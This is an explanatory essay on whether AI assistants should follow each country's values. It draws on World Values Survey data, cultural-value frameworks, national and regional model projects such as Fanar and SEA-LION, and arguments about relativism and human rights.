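# Fitting AI to the values of different countries: the arguments, the experiments and the risks

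## What it means to fit AI to a country's values

Fitting AI to a country's values means changing how an AI system answers or acts so that it better matches what people in that country believe is right or important. The stakes are clearest when users ask for advice. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job abroad that would transform their career. The user is the eldest child, their aging parents need regular help, and the wider family says it is the user's duty to stay.

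An assistant could treat the decision as the user's own and help them weigh the job and arrange care from a distance. Or it could start with the parents' needs and assume the user should stay unless the job is important enough to justify leaving. A Dutch user might find the first answer sensible and the second intrusive, while a Chinese user might find the first cold.

Assistants already vary their advice in this way when users mention where they come from. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put this dilemma and nine others to three leading models and had AI models score the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, with the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). With the same English prompts, the advice averaged 3.05 when the user said "I am from India" and 4.40 when the user named Germany instead. The scoring models knew which country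 each user had named, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

### Value, norm, culture and country

A value is a lasting belief about what matters or how to act, and it guides many judgements. Someone who values family loyalty will consider it in decisions about work, money, marriage and housing. A norm is a narrower rule that a group expects its members to follow in a certain kind of situation, such as the rule that the eldest child looks after the parents. People can share a value and reject the norm that usually goes with it. For example, a daughter who cares deeply about her parents may conclude that she can help them more by earning a foreign salary than by staying with them. An assistant that reproduced only the norm would have nothing useful to offer her.

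*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a review of 127 papers on language technology, defines culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions in a society. Values are one item on its list of cultural elements, along with factual knowledge, dialects, levels of formality and kinds of relationship. An assistant can therefore describe a culture's festivals, dishes and proverbs accurately and still give advice that most people in that culture would reject.

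A country, by contrast, is a territory with a government and a body of law, and its borders rarely contain exactly one culture. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. Religions and languages span many countries, and migrants carry their values with them. Most of the research that Liu and colleagues reviewed nonetheless treats a country or a standard language as a stand-in for a culture. This is practical because pollsters sample by country and companies answer to national regulators, but scholars disagree about whether it is sound. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes the dispute: some scholars argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit.

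### How researchers measure a country's values

AI researchers most often measure a country's values with the World Values Survey (WVS), which academics have repeated in waves since the early 1980s. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, surveyed 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the documentation for the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

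One World Values Survey question comes close to the eldest child's dilemma. Interviewers ask people how far they agree that adult children owe their parents long-term care, and respondents choose one of five answers. The percentages below come from the survey's data for China (2023), Germany (2023) and the Netherlands (2024). They are shares of the people interviewed, not weighted to match each country's population.

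| Answer | China, 2018 | Germany, 2017–18 | Netherlands, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 62.0% | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| Agree | 36.2% | 37.2% | 9.8% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0.6% | 15.1% | 28.4% |
| Disagree | 0.9% | 28.2% | 35.0% |
| Disagree strongly | 0.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% |
| No usable answer | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

Few survey questions separate countries so sharply. About 98% of the Chinese respondents accept the duty, against 48% of the Germans and 12% of the Dutch. But a national average can reveal little about what people in a country think. The survey codes answers from 1 for "agree strongly" to 5 for "disagree strongly", and the average German answer is 2.9, almost exactly "neither agree nor disagree". Only 15% of the Germans gave that answer, so an assistant built to match the national average would express a view that most Germans do not hold.

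People can also give different answers without holding different values. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*, reports similar figures for Germany and the Netherlands from a slightly different mix of surveys, and 93% agreement in Georgia. Christian Smith, a sociologist whom the institute consulted, attributes the differences between countries to historical religious tradition, a family-centred culture and the strength of the welfare state, which reduces the need for children to provide care. A Dutch respondent who rejects the duty may care about old people as much as a Georgian does, but expect a nurse to look after them.

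Single survey items are noisy, so researchers combine them. The best-known summary is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which gives each country two scores. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding sets of answers that rise and fall together. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) report in *Exploring the Unknown* that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions about politics, economic life, sex and other matters.

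The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. At the traditional end, people stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, trust others less and are less tolerant of foreigners and gay people, while people at the self-expression end give more weight to well-being, tolerance and quality of life.

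The eldest child's request relates to both axes. Inglehart and Welzel placed the bond between parents and children on the first axis. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second as a measure of how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. The axes are labels for groups of correlated answers, and the choice of label is partly a judgement. Inglehart and Welzel later conceded that a single dimension of modernization might describe the data well enough.

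Inglehart and Welzel compared how well economic conditions and cultural heritage predict a country's place on the map. By heritage they meant the Protestant, Islamic, Confucian or other tradition that historically shaped a society. On the traditional axis, economic variables alone accounted for 33% of the variation between societies, heritage alone for 56%, and the two together for 76%. On the self-expression axis, economic variables accounted for 76%, heritage for 53%, and the two together for 79%. The two explanations overlap heavily because rich countries cluster in a few traditions, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But if wealth does shape self-expression values, some of what looks like fixed national character will change as a country grows richer, and a system fitted to one wave of the survey will slowly go out of date. The survey's organizers do report a drift towards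 secular and self-expression values, although countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another. They call the drift an "emancipatory moral progression", which implies that it is a moral improvement.

Two older frameworks also turn up constantly in work on AI and culture. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed a survey of IBM employees from 1967 to 1973, and in 1980 proposed four dimensions on which national cultures differ:

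- individualism against collectivism;
- power distance, or how readily people accept unequal power;
- uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguous situations;
- masculinity against femininity, by which Hofstede meant an emphasis on tasks and achievement against one on people and relationships.

Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Surveying a single company kept the employer constant across countries, but the sample did not represent any country's population.

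Shalom Schwartz, also a social psychologist, started from individuals. His theory holds that people everywhere recognize the same ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The ten form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. One of his questionnaires describes a fictional person in a sentence or two and asks how much the respondent resembles that person; the European Social Survey carries a short version with 21 such portraits. On this account, a Chinese and a Dutch eldest child both value achievement and tradition but rank them differently. Fitting an assistant to a country would then mean changing how much weight it gives to values that people everywhere already recognize.

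These comparisons need measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in each country. Wightman and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on whether the WVS value scales meet this condition outside the advanced post-industrial democracies, and studies that found better results for the short Schwartz questionnaire in Europe. The usual measure is thus frequently least reliable in the countries for which people most often demand a local AI.

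### What developers can change for a country

Localization means changing an AI product for one country, in language, content, legal compliance or values. Demand for it comes partly from governments. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, they want AI that they can build together with the company, "not just systems translated into their language". The things a developer can change run roughly from the least to the most contested:

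1. Language. The assistant answers in Estonian or Hindi, and does so well. Hardly anyone objects.
2. Tone. Titles, honorifics and levels of formality differ between societies. *CultureConverse* (2026), a system for testing assistants in simulated conversations set in East and Southeast Asia, includes the choice of the right form of address, and recovery from a wrong one, among the skills it covers.
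3. Local facts. The eldest child needs to know what home care the parents can get and who pays for it. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.
4. Legal compliance. For the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI planned to tailor ChatGPT to local law where that law prohibits certain content, and to inform users when a restriction applies, as reported in Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*.
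5. Default advice. This is what the assistant recommends when the user has not said what matters most to them. *CultureConverse* covers this ground too, with career choices that depend on the family's needs.
6. Moral judgements. Here the assistant would tell the user that leaving the parents is wrong, or that it is not, depending on the country.

The order is only rough. Local facts become contentious when they concern a disputed border or a massacre that a government denies. Tone can carry a moral view, since an honorific expresses a judgement about who owes respect to whom. Complying with the law can bring a country's moral disputes into the product. Semafor gives the hypothetical case of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. That message would at least leave the moral question open, unlike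 an answer that condemned homosexuality.

### The argument in three steps

The case for national fit usually has this form:

1. Countries differ in what their people value.
2. Their AI policies, meaning their laws, strategies and standards for AI, express those values.
3. AI used in a country should therefore follow that country's values.

Step 1 is a factual claim about populations, and results like those on care for parents support it. Step 2 is also a factual claim, but about governments. A law on AI may express what the public values, but it may also come from industrial strategy, fear of a rival state, lobbying, or a text that officials copied from abroad. Step 2 matters because it links obeying a country's rules with respecting its people. If Step 2 is false, a developer can comply with every local law and still go against what most local people believe.

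Step 3 contains the word "should", which the first two steps do not. It doesn't follow from facts about what people value and what governments enact without a further premise about why a country's values should govern the software used there.

One candidate for that premise is a form of relativism, a term used for two claims. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that moral views differ between societies. Normative relativism is the moral claim that people ought to be judged or treated by the standards of their own society. The first does not establish the second. Nearly all the Chinese respondents accept a duty to care for parents and most of the Dutch ones reject it, but this difference does not settle whether an eldest child who moves abroad does anything wrong. Liu and colleagues observe that research on language technology often overlooks the related distinction between the morality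 people hold and the morality they ought to hold. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because a model that accurately predicts a country's survey answers can be used directly to advise that country's citizens.

Normative relativism is itself a standard for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that standards belong to particular societies. It also requires each person to belong to one society, so it gives no clear guidance for a woman raised in Rotterdam by Chinese parents.

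A defender of step 3 can rely on other premises instead. One is self-government: a people has the right to set the rules for a powerful technology on its own territory, whether or not its values are the best ones. Another is usefulness, since advice helps more when it suits the user's life. These premises support different amounts of localization. Usefulness justifies local defaults, but only until the user turns out to disagree with local views. Self-government justifies compliance with legitimate laws, but it is much less clear that it requires an assistant to endorse the morality behind them. Changing an assistant's own moral verdicts from country to country requires something close to normative relativism.

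### Where the positions part

There are three competing positions on which values AI should follow. The first is that AI applications should follow the values of the country where people use them. The second is that the same basic standards should bind AI everywhere, whatever local majorities think. The third is that AI should follow the values of individuals and their communities, because a nation is the wrong unit. The worry behind the third position is an old one in discussions of AI safety. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a widely discussed forum post, points out that people disagree at every level above the individual, even within a household that shares a domestic robot.

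The disagreement is partly about principle and partly about facts that research can check. If national AI policies do not reflect what the public values, supporters of the first position have to say whether they side with the government or the people. Careful experiments would support the third position if they showed that moral differences between countries are small compared with those within them, and the second if they found judgements that nearly all countries share. There is also an engineering question of whether developers can give a model a country's values without stereotyping its people. Even a perfect method would leave open who may decide what a country's values are when its government, majority and minorities disagree.

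## The case for fitting AI to each country's values

Supporters of fitting AI to each country's values appeal to self-determination, usefulness, neutrality and trust. A person can accept any one of these four arguments and reject the others. Only the argument from self-determination directly supports adapting AI to countries in particular. The other three support adapting it to someone's values, but not necessarily a country's.

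All four start from the claim that the same system can work differently in different places. The broadest review is Hagerty and Rubinov's *Global AI Ethics* (2019). A team of social scientists read more than 800 articles and books for it, in over a dozen languages, with a focus on fourteen countries. Hagerty and Rubinov expect AI's social effects to differ markedly from place to place, partly because words such as "fairness" and "privacy" change their meaning. Americans tend to learn that privacy is an individual right, they write, while someone who grew up in China is more likely to think of it as belonging to the family. An assistant that kept a teenager's secrets from the parents would respect the first idea but might violate the second. The review, which Microsoft funded, found hardly any systematic research on AI's social effects anywhere, so its conclusions about AI are forecasts based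 on experience with mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras.

### Neutrality: a model always has defaults

A model that gives advice has to make assumptions about what matters to a user who hasn't said. Those assumptions come from its training text and its developers' choices, so a company that ships the same assumptions worldwide is giving everyone the answers of a particular group. The argument's moral premise is that no group may do this to others without a justification they could accept.

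The assumptions are easy to miss. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat. A typical model replies that frog is generally safe and a delicacy. This answers a question about food hygiene, but in many Arabic-speaking societies the user may well be asking whether eating frog is permissible.

Declining to take sides does not solve the problem. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea. This seemingly even-handed description contradicts the South Korean government's position, and the episode spurred Korean efforts to build domestic models.

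Even a button's label can build in an assumption about how people will use it. In Brazil, Facebook translated "like" as *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". Hagerty and Rubinov retell the story of an indigenous collective that used Facebook to publicize violence by agribusiness militias. People who thought the posts were important did not want to click "enjoy" on them, so the ranking algorithm treated the posts as unpopular and showed them to fewer users.

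Varshney (2023), an IBM researcher, argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that an AI provider behaves like a colonial power if it treats Western moral philosophy as universally correct and leaves no room for other views. Varshney's proposed remedy is open models that local developers can retrain. Jacaranda Health, for instance, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text for use in East Africa, as a step towards a digital health service for mothers.

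The neutrality argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants one global default. A later section covers measurements of how far today's models lean towards Western values. But the argument gives no reason to fit AI to countries in particular, because a national default also reflects some people's values over others'. An assistant tuned to the average Brazilian would still impose the majority's assumptions on the indigenous collective. Varshney therefore wants developers and their communities to choose, and gives states no special role.

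### Self-determination: a people may govern its own institutions

A people has the right to decide how its public institutions treat its members, even if foreign experts would decide better. France, for example, may choose the history syllabus for its schools without proving that it is the best in the world. When AI marks school essays, advises judges or decides which patients a clinic sees first, it takes over part of an institution's judgement, so the people's right extends to deciding how the AI behaves.

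Decolonial writers add that poorer countries have often had no such choice. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, ask whom the rules for AI protect and who has the power to write them. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Another is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they felt it did not reflect their interests. *Global AI Cultures*, in Communications of the ACM, says that large technology companies have refused requests from African regulators.

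The country is a natural unit for this argument, because states run most courts and many schools and clinics, and democracies have procedures by which a people can reach a decision. But the argument establishes only who decides, not what they should choose. A parliament might adopt rules that most citizens would reject in a survey, or copy another country's rules wholesale, and either would be an act of self-determination. So the argument does not directly support matching a model to a country's average answers in the World Values Survey.

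The right also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A government's right to set the school syllabus does not give it the right to decide what an assistant tells an eldest child who asks in private about a job abroad. The right belongs to a people, who may disagree with their rulers. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a Saudi government service that texted a woman's male guardian when she travelled. The service matched Saudi law exactly, but Saudi women protested against it, some on Twitter. A people may also be only part of a state's population. Yew and colleagues point out that Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights over their own data since 1998, against the claims of the federal government.

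### Usefulness: advice has to suit the user's life

Good advice fits the user's aims and circumstances. For many people, these include duties to parents, relatives or a congregation, welcome or not. An adviser who ignores these duties will recommend things the user cannot do, or can do only by making sacrifices the adviser has not noticed.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on Qatar's Arabic AI platform, gives an example from the platform's logs. A user writes that their parents disapprove of their way of life, and asks whether to keep away from them. The model replies that it is fine to set limits or leave for the sake of one's mental health, and that the user does not owe anyone access to their life. The report labels this answer safe but culturally misaligned. One can agree without being a relativist, because a user whose home, income and marriage prospects all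 depend on the family would lose far more from a break than the answer suggests.

Their next example is less convincing. A user asks how to make Caribbean cake, the model gives a traditional recipe for a cake soaked in rum, and the answer gets the same label. But the user asked for that cake. A helpful answer would mention the alcohol and offer a substitute. Counting the recipe itself as a fault enforces a norm, which is a different aim from helping the user.

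A developer can also mistake hardship for culture. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a doctor in California who could not understand why a Mexican immigrant with HIV didn't bring his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs were preventing the visits, and the anthropologist found that the father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work. An assistant fitted to "Mexican values" might have made the same mistake as the doctor.

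Much of the usefulness argument is about language. *SEACrowd* (2024), a collaboration to collect data in Southeast Asian languages, points out that most people in the region do not mainly use English, which limits what English-first AI can do for them in health care and education. The user's country gives only a first guess at which duties apply, and a poor one for migrants and minorities.

### Trust: people reject judgements they find alien

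An AI system in a clinic or a school helps only the people who are willing to use it. If people reject systems whose moral judgements seem alien to them, even an accurate system will do little good until it fits their values.

Fatehkia and colleagues argue that people forgive a wrong fact as a minor error but experience a breach of their norms as disrespect, which also damages the institution that offered the system. They give this as a reason for their work but did not test it. Some users do object to such breaches. In the logs of Qatar's chatbot, they found 822 prompts where users had flagged the answer as culturally wrong and the complaint concerned a norm rather than a fact. We can't tell how common such complaints are without the total number of conversations.

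Other cases in Hagerty and Rubinov's review show how hard it is to predict trust from culture. Some scholars attribute Japan's easy acceptance of robots to Shinto, which recognizes spirits in all beings, but most Japanese families have been unwilling to let robots care for their elderly relatives. People can also distrust a system built in their own country. In India, some people dropped out of HIV treatment because they feared that Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, would expose them. A better match with Indian values would not have eased their fear of what could happen to their data.

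The trust argument supports adapting a system to the people who will use it, and the way to find out what they accept is to ask them, as the studies in a later section do. Their views may or may not divide along national borders. The argument also doesn't show that the trusted answer is correct, since a medical assistant might win more trust by endorsing a popular but useless remedy.

### What non-Western ethical traditions add

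Some writers want more than different defaults. They think that AI ethics rests on a Western picture of the person as a separate, rational chooser, and that other traditions have a better one.

The most common example is Ubuntu, an ethical outlook from sub-Saharan Africa on which people become persons through their relationships with others. Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, uses it to argue that harmful automated decisions are wrong because they violate this relational personhood. Ubuntu also has consequences for privacy law, which usually relies on each person consenting to the use of their own data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) objects that data about one person affects others too, and that the knowledge drawn from data depends on combining many people's records. Individual consent therefore cannot fully protect the interests of everyone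 affected.

The Confucian tradition centres on five relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend, and ruler and subject. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that a Confucian might be wary of any AI that plays the part of a friend or spouse, because the tradition regards genuine feeling and human connection as essential to these roles and AI lacks both. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that AI agents could learn role obligations from Confucian ethics and a preference for low-impact, reversible actions from Daoism.

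These ideas give developers good reason to look beyond Western philosophy, but they are a weak basis for fitting AI to each country because the traditions cross borders and contain dissent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* makes its case for a whole continent. Varshney draws on the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, meaning what is right or wrong in a particular context, and stresses that several Indian schools of thought reject the Vedas, Hinduism's oldest scriptures.

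Many people who hold their culture's moral views think those views are true everywhere. In a talk summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz presents Ubuntu as a moral theory alongside Kant's and utilitarianism. Under Ubuntu, you should save your mother rather than a stranger because of your long communal tie with her. That reason is meant to apply to a Dutch person as much as to a South African. Similarly, a Confucian who believes that children owe their parents care means children everywhere, not just in China. Taking such claims seriously could lead to a richer ethics for AI everywhere, with no national versions.

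Official documents suggest that Chinese and European principles for AI may differ less than the philosophy implies. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compared Chinese and EU principles, found that both promote fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. The Chinese texts add ideals such as harmony and shared responsibility, while the European ones start from individual rights.

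### What the builders of national and regional models do

Several governments and research groups are now acting on these arguments. The table compares Qatar's Fanar with two regional efforts, SEA-LION and Masakhane. AI Singapore describes SEA-LION in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), and *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, profiles Masakhane, an African research network. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

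| Project | Who builds it | Starting model and data | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2.0 (March 2026) | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Google's Gemma 3, trained further on about 120 billion tokens of selected data | Strong Arabic, independence from foreign providers, "alignment with national values" |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (September 2026) | AI Singapore | Nvidia's Nemotron 3, trained further on up to 150 billion tokens: Southeast Asian instruction data, translations, reasoning and code | Better language, reasoning and cultural skills in Southeast Asia |
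| Masakhane | More than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, with local communities in charge | Open models such as Llama and DeepSeek | African languages, cultural values, local control of data |

Fanar deals with values most directly, through FanarGuard, a filter that scores answers for safety and, separately, for cultural alignment. Fatehkia and colleagues listed sensitive topics, including polygamy, inheritance, apostasy, contraception, secularism and homosexuality. They had language models answer questions on these topics twice, once with instructions to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values and once with instructions to reflect Western liberal values. A panel of AI models from Chinese, American and Canadian companies then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the lowest score counted. The scoring guide does not reward impartiality. An answer that "balances conflicting values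 without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3.

To check the filter, three people rated 1,448 answers. The filter's scores differed from theirs by 0.79 points on average, about as much as each rater differed from the other two (0.80). But three people cannot represent more than 400 million Arabic speakers. Fatehkia and colleagues also chose not to model differences among Arab communities and focused on sharp contrasts with the West. The filter therefore applies a regional standard, defined largely by its distance from Western answers, although the values are described as national on Qatar's platform.

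SEA-LION is mostly about language. The new training raised the larger model's score from 49.30 to 63.44 on a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages. The obstacles its builders report also concern language. Nemotron's vocabulary breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION vocabulary, and the further training included no dedicated Filipino data.

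Researchers who test such models for culture often test knowledge. One item in *SEA-NLI* (2026) requires a model to know that Hokkien mee is a noodle dish. An earlier SEA-LION model did better on that benchmark's hard questions than the Google model it was built from, so regional training adds knowledge. But SEA-LION serves Muslim, Buddhist and Catholic populations in several countries, and a single set of values for all of them is hard to imagine.

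Building a model in a country does not guarantee that it will answer questions about that country accurately. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. Alibaba's Qwen2 came first on the Chinese questions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o got 88% of the Korean questions right, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, got 72%. These models are now about two years old, and the questions tested knowledge, not values.

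### Is the real motive industrial independence?

Sceptics say governments want local industry and protection from foreign suppliers, and use culture as a respectable justification. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, reports that "sovereignty" mainly means keeping personal data at home in Europe, building a local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and, in smaller economies, avoiding a loss of access. In September 2026, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

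Companies that sell AI technology encourage governments to link sovereignty with culture. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that sovereign AI systems run on, told a summit of governments in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI deals to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East and so weakened the sovereignty of the countries that granted them. A government that buys "sovereign" AI from abroad may likewise let the vendor decide what sovereignty means.

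Mixed motives do not refute the four arguments, though. If an assistant gives bad advice because it ignores family duties, that advice is bad whatever a ministry's motives for funding a better assistant. Independence is also part of the argument from self-determination. A people has little control over how AI behaves in its courts if a foreign supplier can change or withdraw the system overnight, even if the supplier offers to localize its product, as OpenAI does. Abbas and colleagues make a similar case for Fanar: because Qatar runs the whole platform, it can revise the culturally sensitive parts without anyone else's permission.

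The objection does show that independence and cultural fit are separate goals. A country can own all the chips in its data centres and still run a model with foreign defaults, or it can rent a model from abroad and add a local filter. The number of sovereign AI projects is therefore poor evidence that people want AI with national values. Spending that independence alone would not require is better evidence. Southeast Asian training data would be worth buying for commercial reasons alone, but a government that wanted only an AI industry would have had little use for a filter that checks answers about polygamy and apostasy.

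## The case for common standards across countries

Supporters of common standards want some rules to apply to AI everywhere, even where most people would prefer other rules. They have to show that local opinion does not settle what AI should do. They also need standards that people in very different societies have reason to accept. The main candidate is human rights, which critics have long called a Western invention.

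### From what people believe to what AI should do

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) uses the term "naturalistic fallacy" for moving from facts to a "should" without a further premise. Step 3 of the argument for national fit makes this move. So would someone who argued that an AI assistant should advise a woman against divorcing her husband because most people in her country tell pollsters that divorce is never justified.

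Kim and colleagues reject the obvious candidate for the missing premise, "AI ought to reflect the values of the people around it", because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. A developer could remove the bad examples from the training data, but would then be using their own principles to decide what counts as bad, and would have to defend those principles.

One example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Researchers used the answers to estimate how people in each region weigh, say, a young life against an old one. If people in some region valued the lives of an ethnic minority less, a car that followed their preferences would be less likely to spare members of that minority. The site's designers avoided this by leaving ethnicity out. That was a moral choice of their own, and it made the results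 a less accurate picture of local values.

Some AI research moves directly from a fact about cultures to a claim about what AI should do. *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025) argues that AI must be able to adapt to the values of the culture where it operates, because conduct acceptable in one culture may be unacceptable in another. This difference is a good reason to find out what local people think, but it doesn't settle whether to act on their views. Philosophers can make the same mistake. According to *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights*, even a correct account of Confucian or Ubuntu values would not justify the conclusions about rights that some scholars draw from it.

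Local beliefs still matter when advising the woman, but as facts about her situation, like the rent she would have to pay after a divorce. They matter because advice should serve the person who asked, and that principle applies in every country.

Hongladarom (2021) disputes the gap between facts and norms. *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism* argues that norms are justified when they help people reach goals they cherish, and which goals they cherish is a fact. On this view, facts about modern society are enough to show that people ought to respect each other's privacy. One can reply that the argument rests on the unstated assumption that people ought to pursue what their society cherishes. Hongladarom concedes that if the world returned to feudalism, the privacy norm would disappear.

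Someone who derives norms from facts can still support common standards rather than a separate morality for each country's AI. Hongladarom thinks that trade, communication and international agreements have created a single social world in which equal rights are already the prevailing norm.

### Why relativism does not lead to tolerance

Many people who want AI to follow local values dislike imposing values on others, and relativism seems to support them. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to warn against judging remote people by other societies' standards, and says developers should consider each culture's particular morals.

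Besides descriptive and normative relativism, there is metaethical relativism, which holds that a statement like "polygamy is wrong" can be true in one society and false in another. Brey (2007) observes in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?* that defences of this view usually start from the fact that societies disagree. But one of the societies may be mistaken, and the disagreement may be less fundamental than it looks. *Glocalization of bioethics* retells an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which one group ate their dead and another buried them, both out of respect.

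A duty of tolerance is useful only if it applies to intolerant people, and relativism cannot make it apply to them. The people of one country might believe they must spread their way of life abroad, and their companies might export an assistant designed to do that. Normative relativism requires others to judge these people by the standards of their own society, which they are following and would violate if they stopped. To condemn the export, a critic needs a principle that holds whatever the exporters believe, such as every people's right to run its own affairs. That principle isn't relative to any society, so the critic has accepted at least one common standard.

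A relativist could reply that tolerance is simply a value of their own society. This is consistent, and it gives a Dutch developer a reason not to impose Dutch values on other countries, but it gives no such reason to a developer from a society that does not value tolerance.

The principle that justifies tolerance also tends to protect individuals. If a nation deserves respect because its members have their own lives to lead, then a woman who disagrees with her neighbours about divorce deserves respect for the same reason. It would be odd to protect her neighbours' values from a foreign company without also protecting her from her neighbours.

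Relativism also undermines international rules. In *What Should We Share?*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2009) argues that a shared ethical framework for technology must allow its members to condemn any member who breaks it. If each culture's judgements are equally legitimate, such criticism makes no sense, and there is little point in making an agreement.

### Wong on culture as an excuse

Officials and companies can appeal to culture without believing in relativism, simply because it gets them out of a rule. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, sets out the problem for AI, and the argument runs as follows:

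1. Cultural differences make it hard to hold AI everywhere to the same ethical standard.
2. Bad actors can exploit this in two ways. They can deny that the local culture has the value in question, such as privacy, or they can claim that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention.
3. The usual reply is that human rights are universal and give AI governance a framework that can be enforced globally.
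4. People who make this reply have neglected culture, although human rights theorists have long recognized that it matters.
5. Their approach may therefore not apply straightforwardly outside the West. It is also philosophically incomplete, because it does not explain what part culture should play, if any.

In the divorce case, a ministry might offer either excuse, telling a developer that the country's people have no concept of violence within marriage or that they put the unity of the family first.

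The first excuse is a factual claim that researchers can check. Brey suggests looking at a society's concepts, laws and behaviour, including what people disapprove of and feel guilty about. Neighbours who hide a beaten wife are acting on a value even if no law names it. Wong adds in a 2009 paper that a culture may lack a concept today but still have the moral resources to justify it.

The second excuse can be true and still not be a justification. A people may value family unity and also believe that a violent husband has forfeited his wife's loyalty. Even if they do not believe this, the fact that they hold a view does not make it right.

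Some of the advocacy for human rights shows the neglect in step 4. Data & Society's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends human rights partly because they are less open than ethical standards to the charge of cultural relativism. Donahoe and Metzger argue that the human rights framework already has wide global legitimacy. Neither point is an answer to an official who accepts human rights in general but insists that the local culture understands them differently.

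Wong proposes keeping the human rights approach and building cultural values into it, for "both philosophical and instrumental reasons". The philosophical reason is that a theory of rights needs a way to tell when a cultural difference should change what a right requires and when it is only an excuse. The practical reason is that rules have to work in places with different values. Hongladarom reads the proposal the same way, holding that culture does not take priority over rights but that serious thought about culture should shape the case for them.

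An older debate gives some support to the practical reason. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), a report on a workshop about East Asia, suggests that rights with local roots are easier to enforce because their legitimacy comes from within the culture. One participant, the philosopher Roger Ames, thought shame might be a stronger means of social control than law in Confucian China. These were scholars' judgements, and the workshop did not test them.

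A drawback of the proposal is that if cultural values help to interpret rights, somebody has to say what those values are, and it will usually be a government. Wong therefore needs a test that separates a fair local interpretation from one that merely suits the government. *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), a later chapter on the same problem, still leaves some questions open.

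### Human rights as a floor

A floor is a set of minimum standards that apply everywhere, with anything beyond them decided locally. The usual source is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles cover everything from life and liberty to education and marriage. The nearest equivalent for AI is a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. ICNL, an organization that works on civil society law, points out that all UNESCO member states endorsed the recommendation, which rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

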